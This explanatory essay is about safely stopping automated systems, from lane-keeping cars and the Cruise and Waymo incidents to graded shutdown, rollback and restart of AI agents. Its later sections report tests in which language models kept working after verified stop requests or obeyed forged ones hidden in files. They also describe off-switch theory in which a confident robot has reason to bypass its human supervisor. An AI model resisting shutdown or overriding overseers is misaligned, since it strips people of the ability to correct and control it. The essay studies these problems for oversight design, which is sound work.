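*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping, in which the system drives while a person sits in the driver's seat. It applies at speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a demand, which it must escalate within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system can begin a minimum risk manoeuvre ten seconds after the demand started, or immediately if the car or the system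 has a severe failure.

During the manoeuvre, the system should aim to slow the car at no more than 4.0 m/s². It may brake harder very briefly, for example to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure. The system turns on the hazard lights at the start but suspends them during a lane change. Once the car has stopped, it may not move off without manual input, and nobody can reactivate the system until the next engine start. This restart lock is similar to the one on a remotely stopped truck, except that the person in the car can lift it.

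From 130 km/h, a car braking at 4.0 m/s² needs about nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. If it holds its speed during the ten-second demand, it covers another 361 metres first. The car therefore travels nearly 70% of the total distance during that warning period, a slightly larger share than the Oak Ridge school bus travelled during the delay before its engine cut. Once braking, the car decelerates about fifteen times as hard as the bus did while coasting.

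The regulation is less strict about where the car stops. It requires the stopping area that reduces risk the most "under the given circumstances", which could be an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the slowest lane of traffic or the car's own lane. Only systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. A car can therefore comply by stopping in a live lane with its hazard lights flashing. That may be the best option left to a car with failing sensors, but it could still endanger the drivers behind it.

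Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, makes the same objection to the term. A minimal risk condition is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk may still be high. Some newer regulatory documents use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Two months earlier, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE had found that the reporting rules then under discussion did not require a report when a car reached its risk condition in an unsafe location, and did not define such a location.

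### The Cruise car that moved again

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, stopped and then started moving again. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
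|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The other car hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a standstill |
| 1.83 s | It moves off to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect to its video and audio |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip makes the system begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest |

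The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and caused severe injuries. The law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator calls this second movement a "pullover maneuver". The maneuver was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if the pedestrian's body had not caused wheel slip.

The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic would have been sensible after a light knock from the side, but there was a person under the car. The safest thing was to stay put, and the car did so for only a twentieth of a second. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them.

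Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance. The timeline supports this, since the assistants connected a little over three seconds after the car first stopped, when it was moving again. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps. But their video was slightly delayed, so they might have needed longer to understand the scene.

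Cruise also had a reason to want its cars out of the way. Its stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic in widely reported incidents earlier that year, and Koopman thinks the criticism may have influenced the design. Regulation 157 did not govern this car, and the regulation's restart lock might not have prevented the second movement anyway. The lock applies after a minimum risk manoeuvre, but the Cruise car had just made an emergency stop. The regulation allows a car to drive off automatically after an emergency stop, although a separate clause requires the system to respond to a collision as national traffic rules demand, for example by stopping.

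### The Waymo cars that waited

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Bloomberg Government, 2025; Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that videos showed several Waymo robotaxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

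Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but requests spiked, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

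Such a precaution can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose a support team can answer ten requests a minute. It mostly keeps up when nine arrive each minute. If twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two every minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes twelve minutes to reach the front. Many of those cars are stopped in intersections, even though each is doing what its designers intended.

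According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Railway controllers know this problem well, but a robotaxi company with a small fleet could ignore it for years.

Waymo eventually replaced the scattered stops with a coordinated one. It paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It also began giving the cars information about regional power outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

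The lessons of the two cases are compatible, even though Cruise's car needed to wait for a human and Waymo's cars waited too long for one. Koopman's advice concerns the moments after a collision. Collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once, so a support team can usually answer quickly. During a power cut, the same request comes from the whole fleet at once. Designers can reasonably make a car wait for help after a crash if they have also decided what it should do when no help comes.

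### What is the system holding up?

A designer looking for a safe state can ask what depends on the system, and what happens to it if the system stops. This may be a physical load, a temperature, a flow of traffic or the only record of an unfinished task. Very little depends on an AI agent that drafts reports, so an operator can usually just switch it off.

Perez imagines an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat. If the operator halts only the agent, the oven may well stay at its last setting. The stop command has to turn off the oven too, or the oven needs a thermostat that works without the agent.

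In a harder scenario from Perez, an agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, and their capacity takes days to return. Some countries do depend on desalination, and in early September 2026 a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. To stop such an agent safely, an operator needs another way to allocate power, ready beforehand, and a reserve of water for the days until the plants recover.

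Whether it is safe to stop can also change within a single task. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new server and deletes each batch from the old server before it has finished writing the copy. Halting it between batches is harmless, but halting it during a batch could destroy records. It is better to change the task so that the agent checks each copy before deleting the original. Stopping is then tolerable at any moment, and nobody has to time the order well.

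Someone must also decide which component chooses the safe state. The Cruise car pulled over because its software had misjudged the crash, and the same error made pulling over dangerous. Process plants generally keep their safety logic separate from the ordinary controls for this reason. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can halt "in a safe state", but leaves the designer to work out what that state is. If an operator is stopping an agent because its judgement looks faulty, the agent should not choose how to finish. The runtime, or another program outside the agent's control, can hold a fallback that people chose and tested beforehand.

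## Slowing an AI agent down in stages

A graded stop takes an AI agent's abilities away one at a time. It starts with the speed at which the agent acts and ends with its ability to start again, much as a category 1 stop brings a robot arm to rest before cutting its power. Engineers have proposed several such ladders for agents, and together they give about seven rungs. For the agent that pays supplier invoices, these would be:

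| Rung | What the operator removes | What still runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit the rate | Speed, say from six payments a minute to one | The whole job, more slowly |
| 2. Remove the riskiest tools | Payments and deletions | Reading, matching invoices, writing to suppliers |
| 3. Require approval for each action | The freedom to act alone | The agent proposes and a person releases |
| 4. Pause and save state | All new steps | Work that other systems have already accepted |
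| 5. Undo or compensate | The effects of unfinished work, where possible | A recovery program, or staff |
| 6. End the process and revoke credentials | The instance and its access | Work that other systems have already accepted |
| 7. Lock restart | The ability to relaunch | Logs, and any replacement for the agent |

An operator can skip rungs, and in an emergency may go straight to the sixth.

### What continues after the stop

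A vehicle keeps rolling after its engine cuts out, and the school bus in the Oak Ridge tests would have coasted about 1,120 ft. An AI agent's process does nothing more once the operating system ends it, but the effects of its earlier actions continue in other systems. A supplier may have the agent's order in a queue, or a bank may have accepted a transfer but not yet settled it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, also mentions scheduled actions and programs the agent launched that run independently of it.

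Friction eventually stops a truck, but the effects of an agent's actions can keep growing after the agent stops. For example, a supplier that has received a mistaken order from the agent will still pack it, ship it and send an invoice.

Slowing an agent also achieves less than slowing a truck. A truck's kinetic energy depends on the square of its speed, so at half speed it carries a quarter of the energy into a collision. An agent at half speed makes half as many payments in a given time, but each one is as large as before. Slowing the agent gives people more time to notice a problem without making any single action less harmful. For example, an agent limited to one action an hour can still use that action to delete a company's only customer database.

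*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's state from the state of the world. An operator can always return the agent's context to an earlier point by deleting the later text, but can reverse only some of the agent's changes to the world. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) places the boundary at the "action commit", the moment a tool call leaves the agent's system. Before then, the call can be blocked within that system. Afterwards, someone has to compensate for it. In the invoice example, the boundary falls between payments twenty-three and twenty-four.

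### Limiting the rate and removing tools

The runtime can limit an agent's rate by holding each request until its turn. An operator might need three minutes to look into the changed bank details. In that time, the invoice agent would submit eighteen payments at a rate of one every ten seconds, but only three at one a minute. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones.

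A rate limit needs to restrict the quantity that could cause harm. If an agent makes payments, a limit in dollars per hour would be safer than a cap on the number of payments, which doesn't restrict their size. Before doing anything else, the operator should block the agent from starting copies of itself, since each copy might get its own allowance.

Removing an agent's tools limits how much harm it can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the set of available tools as the most direct way to control what an agent can bring about. The same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another.

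*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes AgentWarden, a system that restricts an agent's tools by rewriting the instructions that tell the agent which tools it has and by putting forbidden tools on a list that the runtime enforces. The list takes effect without restarting the gateway the agent works through. Only the list reliably blocks a tool, because an agent might still try one that its instructions leave out. Rewriting the instructions also helps, because an agent that does not know why its requests are failing may keep repeating them.

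This stage can fail if the agent can use its remaining tools to produce the same effect. An agent without its payment tool can still e-mail a clerk and ask for a transfer. The operator might also remove too much. If the payment tool also cancels payments, revoking it makes the twenty-third payment harder to recover. Splitting such a tool beforehand is better because the runtime can then block new payments while still allowing status checks and cancellations.

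Software can take these steps without waiting for a person, provided it can only tighten the limits on the agent. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent, a system in which an agent's permissions can narrow automatically but need separate approval to widen. Wireless Matrix's trucks followed the same rule, since only the call centre could re-enable them.

### Approval and pausing

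At the third stage, the agent prepares each action and the runtime holds it until a person releases it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes a convenient form of this called write staging, in which the agent's changes go into a draft layer and reach the company's real records only when someone promotes the draft. The invoice agent's draft would be a list of seventeen proposed payments, each with its amount and bank details. A reviewer could compare the details with last month's before any money moves.

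The reviewer is the weak point, because an agent that proposes six payments a minute leaves ten seconds to check each one, and people who see many harmless requests start approving them without looking. Anthropic and Perplexity both called this approval fatigue a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Keeping the rate limit in place helps by limiting requests to a number that people can check. Without it, requests could pile up, as they did for Waymo during the San Francisco power cut.

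The approval rule can also be too narrow. If it covers only "sending external e-mail", an agent might share a document with an outsider without needing approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* therefore ties approval to the capability, in this case getting information out of the company, whichever tool the agent uses. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

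A pause stops all new steps. Ideally, the runtime lets the current step finish, records the result and saves the agent's state so that the job can continue later. But *ResearchGym* (2026), which ran AI agents on research tasks lasting 12 to 24 hours, found that an interrupted run can leave a tool call in the record without a result. If a pause interrupted the twenty-third payment, the record would show that the agent requested it but not what happened next.

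Saving an agent's state may also leave parts of it out. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve systems that save and restore agents. Some save the conversation and the progress of the task, others save the files the agent is working on, and others save a whole virtual machine with its memory and running programs. Restoring an agent can cause errors when the parts come from different moments. For example, an agent might repair a faulty file, test it and note that the test passed. If a restore brings back the note with the old file, the agent may release the faulty version, believing it passed the test.

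Even a complete copy goes out of date during the pause. For example, an employee on a saved list of recipients may have left the company. New instructions do not reliably fix this. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six models by adding to, revising or withdrawing requests partway through web tasks. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. An operator who pauses the invoice agent and tells it to leave out one supplier should therefore check the next batch before releasing it.

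### Undoing unfinished work

Database engineers use a method called a saga to undo a long job. They divide the job into small transactions and pair each with a compensating operation. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating operations for the steps already taken. It would cancel an order, for example, and might request a refund for a payment. Neither restores the earlier state exactly, since the supplier may charge a fee or refuse.

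Some actions cannot be compensated for, such as sending an e-mail that someone has already read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes sorting actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group.

Many companies have had to undo an agent's work. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue through agent failures. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works (about 6%) offered any rollback mechanism.

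Rolling back only the agent can make things worse, because it may lose its record of what it has done. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with an invoice workflow in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. One step both submitted the payment and collected the receipt, and LangGraph saved the state only after the whole step was complete. When the workflow failed after submitting the payment but before collecting the receipt, the restored agent's record showed the payment as approved but not yet made, so the agent paid again under the same approval.

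The usual protection is to attach a unique number to each request so that the payment service can recognise and ignore repeats. This works only if the service supports these numbers and the agent's saved state keeps them. Wu and colleagues point out that agents use many outside services, some of which may not support them.

The agent's own model is a poor choice for planning the repairs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for prompting a language model to work out what to pass to the compensating tools, since the model may invent the answer. A separate recovery program with its own credentials avoids this problem and can still run after the agent's process has ended.

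### Ending the process and locking restart

A hard stop has several parts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, lists revoking credentials, blocking outbound traffic, freezing queues and ending the isolated environments in which agents run. Each measure covers a gap in the others. If the operator ends only the process, another program could still use the agent's credentials. Revoking only the credentials doesn't stop orders already in the company's queue from going out. Freezing the queue is the only listed measure that can stop actions the agent has already handed over, and it works only for queues the company controls.

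Stopping an agent may even trigger a new task. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. The operator has to disable that task before ending the agent. For this reason, Lu proposes that the environment keep a record of everything each agent starts or delegates, which the agents cannot change. A shutdown controller uses the record to cancel tasks and schedules and to revoke access. An independent verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions. If the record has gaps, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work as well.

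Stopping an agent can also put whatever depends on it at risk. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework written largely at Barclays, warns that stopping a trading agent partway through may leave positions unhedged. For example, the agent might have bought shares but not yet made the offsetting trade that limits the possible loss. For a service that must continue, Lu proposes having a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

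The restart lock comes last because the earlier stages are of little use if the agent restarts by itself. Many server platforms treat the end of a program as a crash and restart it automatically. Saved instructions and scheduled jobs can also restart it hours later, so the lock has to cover every way the job could start again. If the only person who can lift the lock is away, it can stay on too long and leave suppliers unpaid.

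### What guidance and products offer

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a May meeting of AI safety scientists, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It makes interruptibility one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It says human operators should be able to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point", and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls they use to do this. Developers should build controls that range from throttling and pausing, through isolation, to full termination. The companies that deploy agents set the thresholds in proportion to the severity of the problem. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for both halting it and reversing its effects.

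This is a non-binding statement of good practice. In one respect it also goes beyond what engineers can do, since nobody can reverse every action at any point. But it makes a particular party responsible for cleaning up, which many discussions of stop buttons leave out. McEachran (2026) reports in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that Congress is considering a similar range of measures in the AI Kill Switch Act, which aims to make developers throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

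*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework by three IBM employees, describes a series of steps close to the Singapore one. It starts with throttling individual tool calls, followed by pausing the agent, isolating it from sensitive resources and finally using a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. The paper also proposes that companies commit to numerical targets, such as halting a hospital agent's unauthorised attempts to read patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. It gives no measurements to show that a system can meet these targets.

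Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the agent working for as long as possible. Their framework has four levels before termination:

1. The agent continues, with closer monitoring and human checks on high-risk decisions.
2. It may finish its current task but cannot make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. It loses certain tools, or gets read-only versions of them.
4. It moves to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic responses but do nothing.

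The fourth level has no counterpart in trucking. It lets investigators see what the agent would have done next, at no risk to anyone outside. Leaving the invoice agent at this level without telling the finance department would be a mistake, because the agent would report payments that never happened.

In tests on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only about 58% of attempts while they were under way. Language models wrote the scenarios and judged the results. The tests did not compare graded containment with an abrupt halt, so the case for a graded approach rests on argument and on experience with other machines. Nobody seems to have run timed tests of stopping agents like those the Oak Ridge team ran with vehicles on a test track.

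Existing products cover many of these stages. TechTarget describes governors that limit an agent's spending and rate of calls, and circuit breakers that automatically halt part of an agent when it crosses a limit. A session quarantine suspends one thread of work or one queue of transactions without crashing the rest. A hard stop cuts the agent's network connections, shuts down its containers and revokes its keys. Platforms from Covasant, ServiceNow and Zenity can trace an agent's actions and withdraw its permissions. Products offer the least for the fifth stage, where rollback mostly means restoring databases and files. TechTarget also recommends shutdown drills on agents in production, to measure the response time and check that credentials stop working.

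Cloud providers have similar controls for agents that run short of memory or computing capacity. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* describes five levels of maturity, from the lowest, where staff reduce an agent's service by hand, if at all, to a fourth where alarms that combine several signals trigger the reduction automatically, and a fifth above that. A company that has built these controls for overload could presumably also use them when an agent shows signs of misbehaviour.

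### When a graded stop is worth its cost

An agent can go on doing harm while an operator winds it down, and an abrupt halt leaves more to repair. A simple rule compares the two. Suppose the agent is causing harm at a rate of *h* dollars a minute, and a graded stop brings this evenly to zero over *T* minutes. The average rate during the wind-down is *h*/2, so the total harm is *hT*/2. The graded stop is better when

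*hT*/2 < clean-up cost after an abrupt halt − clean-up cost after a graded stop.

The delay before the order reaches the agent does not appear, because it is the same in both cases.

In an invented example, halting the invoice agent abruptly leaves $8,000 of repairs, mostly staff time spent tracing unconfirmed payments and correcting the accounts. A ten-minute wind-down leaves $400. The wind-down saves $7,600 in repairs but allows 5*h* in harm, so the two options break even when *h* is $1,520 a minute. The operator should wind the agent down if it is only filing invoices under the wrong department, but halt it if it is sending a $5,000 payment to a fraudster every minute.

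The result depends on how quickly the harm falls. If the agent keeps running at full capacity until near the end of the wind-down, the harm is close to *hT* and the break-even drops to about $760. A shorter wind-down raises the break-even, provided the agent still has time to finish the important work. If five minutes were enough to cut repair costs to $1,400, the break-even would be $2,640.

Operators seldom know *h* in time. When the operator in the invoice example presses stop, they know only that several suppliers' bank details changed overnight. The cause could be fraud, or the suppliers' bank may have merged with another. A rough estimate can still help, but the operator should use the expected harm rather than the most likely harm. Suppose there is a 95% chance of an innocent explanation, with harm of $100 a minute, and a 5% chance of a fraud costing $50,000 a minute. The expected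 harm is $2,595 a minute. This is above the break-even, so an abrupt halt is better under the rule, even though the most likely explanation is innocent.

A better reply is to stop the irreversible actions first. The runtime can block new payments immediately and give the agent ten minutes to check the twenty-third payment and record where it left off. If payments account for 90% of the harm, only a tenth of *h* remains during the wind-down, and the break-even rises to $15,200 a minute. That makes the graded stop the better choice in the uncertain case too. Blocking payments at once might create some repairs of its own, but even if that reduced the saving from $7,600 to $5,000, the break-even would be $10,000 a minute. International's truck did something similar under extreme depowering, losing most of its speed within a minute and then crawling.

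This reply holds only if someone has sorted the actions beforehand, because there is no time to do it during an incident, and if the remaining tools are fairly harmless. If an attacker controls the agent, even reading is dangerous, since nobody can take back a customer list once it has left the company. An abrupt halt is then the right choice, even with the $8,000 cost of repairs.

### Restarting

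A hard stop can destroy evidence that investigators need. Ending a process erases its working memory, and rebuilding its environment may erase its files. If there is time, the operator should save the agent's state before ending the process. Otherwise, the operator can contain the agent and preserve its memory by disconnecting the machine from the network and leaving it switched on.

The material worth keeping includes:

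- the agent's instructions, configuration and model version;
- every tool call with its response, or a note that none arrived;
- the approvals it received and the credentials it used;
- its stored memory, schedules and queues;
- a record of the stop itself, with who ordered it, when and why.

These records are useful only if the agent could not have altered them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents without write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Khan and colleagues also propose attaching a cryptographic signature to each tool call so that later changes can be detected.

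Before work resumes, someone independent of the agent should be able to show that the old work has stopped, including anything the agent scheduled or delegated. They should also be able to show that the cause is known and the configuration has passed a fresh check. Lu also requires a fresh check of any stored memory that the agent will reuse. Every outside action should have a status of done, not done or compensated, and the permissions and approvals should still be valid. If investigators cannot find the cause, the company can restart the agent with fewer tools or do the job another way.

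The operator must also choose where the job resumes. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document. The first saved version was approved, and a later one contains an experimental edit that failed a check. Resuming from the later version would build on the failed edit, while starting over would discard the approved work, so the agent should return to the first version. If the approval has since expired, the agent may have no safe point to resume from until a person decides how to proceed.

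A restarted agent can then go back through the stages in reverse order. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends introducing agents in phases, expanding their access as evaluations support it, and the same approach suits an agent restarted after a stop. The invoice agent would begin with read-only access and check the supplier's portal to see whether the twenty-third payment went through. Staff would confirm the changed bank details by calling the suppliers on numbers they already had. The agent could then propose the remaining seventeen payments for approval, one at a time, and return to normal speed after a few batches without problems.

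## Warning before the stop: the driver, the users and the agent

In the school bus's three runs at road speed during FMCSA's track tests, the cab alarm sounded 29, 24 and 17 seconds before the engine cut out. The bus travelled about 730 to 1,210 ft in that time. That gives a driver enough time to clear a junction or level crossing, or to finish a turn while the power steering still works.

The driver may have done nothing wrong. FMCSA's product guide lists engine faults, overdue maintenance and departures from a planned route among the reasons for disabling a vehicle. A carrier might also want to stop a driver who has just failed a drug test. A warning lets these drivers choose where to stop and tell the dispatcher if the order is a mistake. According to the guide, a dispatcher can also talk to the driver before deciding. Getting no answer can be informative too, as it was for the managers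 of the hijacked tanker.

A warning is more useful when its length is known. On a slower run that morning, the driver of the same bus had only four seconds, and a driver who might have four seconds or 29 can't plan much. MAGTEC's truck first slowed 63 seconds after the alarm in one case and 73 seconds after it in another.

In a hijacking, the alarm also warns the hijacker, who may speed up or threaten the driver. Stopping the truck immediately without an alarm is also unsafe, because the driver may still be in the cab and the hijacker may guess who caused the stop. For this reason, according to FMCSA's study, operators do not normally trigger the shutdown at once. The driver enters a duress code that silently alerts a control centre. When MAGTEC demonstrated this, the alarm sounded 3 minutes 14 seconds after the driver entered the code, and the truck began to slow 39 seconds later. With GlenHugh's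 system, the driver can hand over the truck and get out, and the truck shuts down after a few minutes. Some vendors' systems flash a truck's lights to help the police find it, but often do not do so after a duress code.

A warning helps if the recipient will use the time to make the stop safer. An operator stopping an AI agent can warn the people who rely on it, the runtime that has to save its work, or the model itself. The operator can give any one of these warnings without the others.

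### The people who rely on the agent

Perez describes a stop in June 2026 that left users little time to prepare. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers had access to Mythos, and some of them may have lost a security tool while using it. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

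Users can have days of notice before a planned stop. They need to know what will stop and when, what will happen to unfinished work, and what they can use instead. In the invoice example, the finance staff would want to know that the last seventeen payments won't go out, so they can pay an urgent one by hand. They might also know something the operator doesn't, for example, that the suppliers' bank really has merged with another.

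Advance notice can also help an attacker. If an attacker has taken over an employee's account and is directing the agent through it, a warning that the agent will stop in ten minutes gives the attacker a reason to hurry. In that case, the operator should stop the agent first and inform people afterwards, unless someone's safety depends on the agent. For example, a hospital ward that uses an agent to watch for dangerous drug combinations has to know immediately that the monitoring has stopped.

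### A grace period for the runtime

Operating systems have had a two-step stop for decades. On Linux and similar systems, the first step is to send a program SIGTERM, a signal that serves as a request to exit. Programmers can write code that responds by saving work and closing connections, but a program can also ignore the signal. The second step is SIGKILL, which ends the program without running any more of its code and which the program cannot block.

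To shut down a program, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, stops sending it new requests, runs any clean-up command the developers have supplied, and then sends SIGTERM. If the program is still running when the grace period ends, Kubernetes sends SIGKILL. The grace period is 30 seconds by default and includes the time taken by the clean-up command. Because the timer runs outside the program, a faulty program cannot extend its own deadline.

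Thirty seconds is plenty for a web server that answers most requests in under a second, but it may be too short for an agent. Suppose a supplier's portal takes 45 seconds to confirm a payment, and the order to stop arrives just after the agent submits one. SIGKILL would end the runtime 15 seconds before the confirmation, leaving the payment in doubt, which the grace period should prevent. If saving the agent's state takes another ten seconds, the grace period should be at least 55 seconds. The runtime also has to refuse new payments once it receives SIGTERM, because an agent that pays an invoice every ten seconds could otherwise submit five more before the grace period ends.

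None of this requires a message to the model. The runtime can wait for the portal's response, record it and save the conversation while the model is idle. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit of a grace period without deciding whether to trust the model.

### Why the model is the hard case

Warning the model as well could save the staff hours. Its context may contain details that would be tedious to recover from a log, such as a supplier's promise to send a corrected invoice, and it could pass these on in a short handover note. But the operator may doubt the model's judgement, and some models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

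Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, studied the milder problem of whether a model keeps working after a request to stop. They inserted such requests into recorded software tasks and gave each model a way to check the sender's digital signature. Across 63,000 trials, the seven models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller open-weight model, reached 11.7% on one set. The researchers blocked the models' commands on the benchmark tasks, so the results show how models respond to a request, not whether a real stop would have worked.

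Models complied most often when the request to stop said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, perhaps because this removes the reason to finish. A message that the token budget was nearly gone could make a model rush to finish, even though the message also ordered it to stop. Kimi K3 responded to one with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Operators should avoid making a warning sound like a deadline for the task.

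Some of the non-compliance was fairly reasonable. In one trial, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but asked to defer it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. A grace period would allow for this, provided the operator sets its length and the model cannot extend it. Other cases are harder to excuse. On the recordings of real developers' sessions, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had verified the request.

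Models did worse when they had no way to check who was asking. Without the signature check, Fable 5's non-compliance on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also hid 32 unauthorised stop requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in response to 26 of them, and Fable 5 to only one. A model that cannot verify a warning may ignore a real one or obey a forged one, and training it to avoid one error could easily make the other more common.

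### Learning as if no interruption will come again

Theorists have asked how to build agents that would not resist being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, considers reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one step, going outside then earns 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though its designers meant the shutdowns only to protect it from the rain.

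The proposed remedy is for the agent to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its choices approach the ones that would be best without interruptions, however people have interrupted it along the way. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property. After each step, it moves its estimate of an action's value towards

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

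where *r* is the reward just received, *γ* is a discount on future rewards, and the last term is the value of the best action available in the next situation. If a person then prevents the robot from taking that best action, the estimate does not change. A related algorithm called Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by substituting the action that the agent would have chosen by itself.

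The proof requires that a press of the button sometimes has no effect while the agent is learning, which is awkward for anyone who wants an emergency stop. The condition is needed because an agent that people always interrupt in the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. The chance that a press works rises towards certainty over time. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy-search algorithms, which developers often use to train language models.

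The approach does little to help with warnings, because an agent that behaves as if no interruption is coming has no reason to prepare its work for one. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that interruptions announced in advance "may require a completely different solution".

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes nearly the opposite approach and has the agent treat a human's decision to stop it as information. A robot that aims to do whatever is best for a human is considering an action without knowing how good it would be for them. It can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

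Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best to leave the switch alone.

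This advantage disappears if the robot is certain. If it has no doubt that the action is worth +10, then both acting and waiting are worth 10, and the slightest chance that the human will wrongly refuse makes waiting worse. Human error also matters when the robot is unsure. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, then waiting in the first example is worth

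0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This stays above zero until the human is wrong 43% of the time. The same calculation gives much lower limits for a more confident robot.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate at which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
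| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Past the limit in the first row, the robot switches itself off, which does no harm. Past the limits in the other rows, it bypasses the human, so a very confident robot has a reason to override even a fairly competent supervisor.

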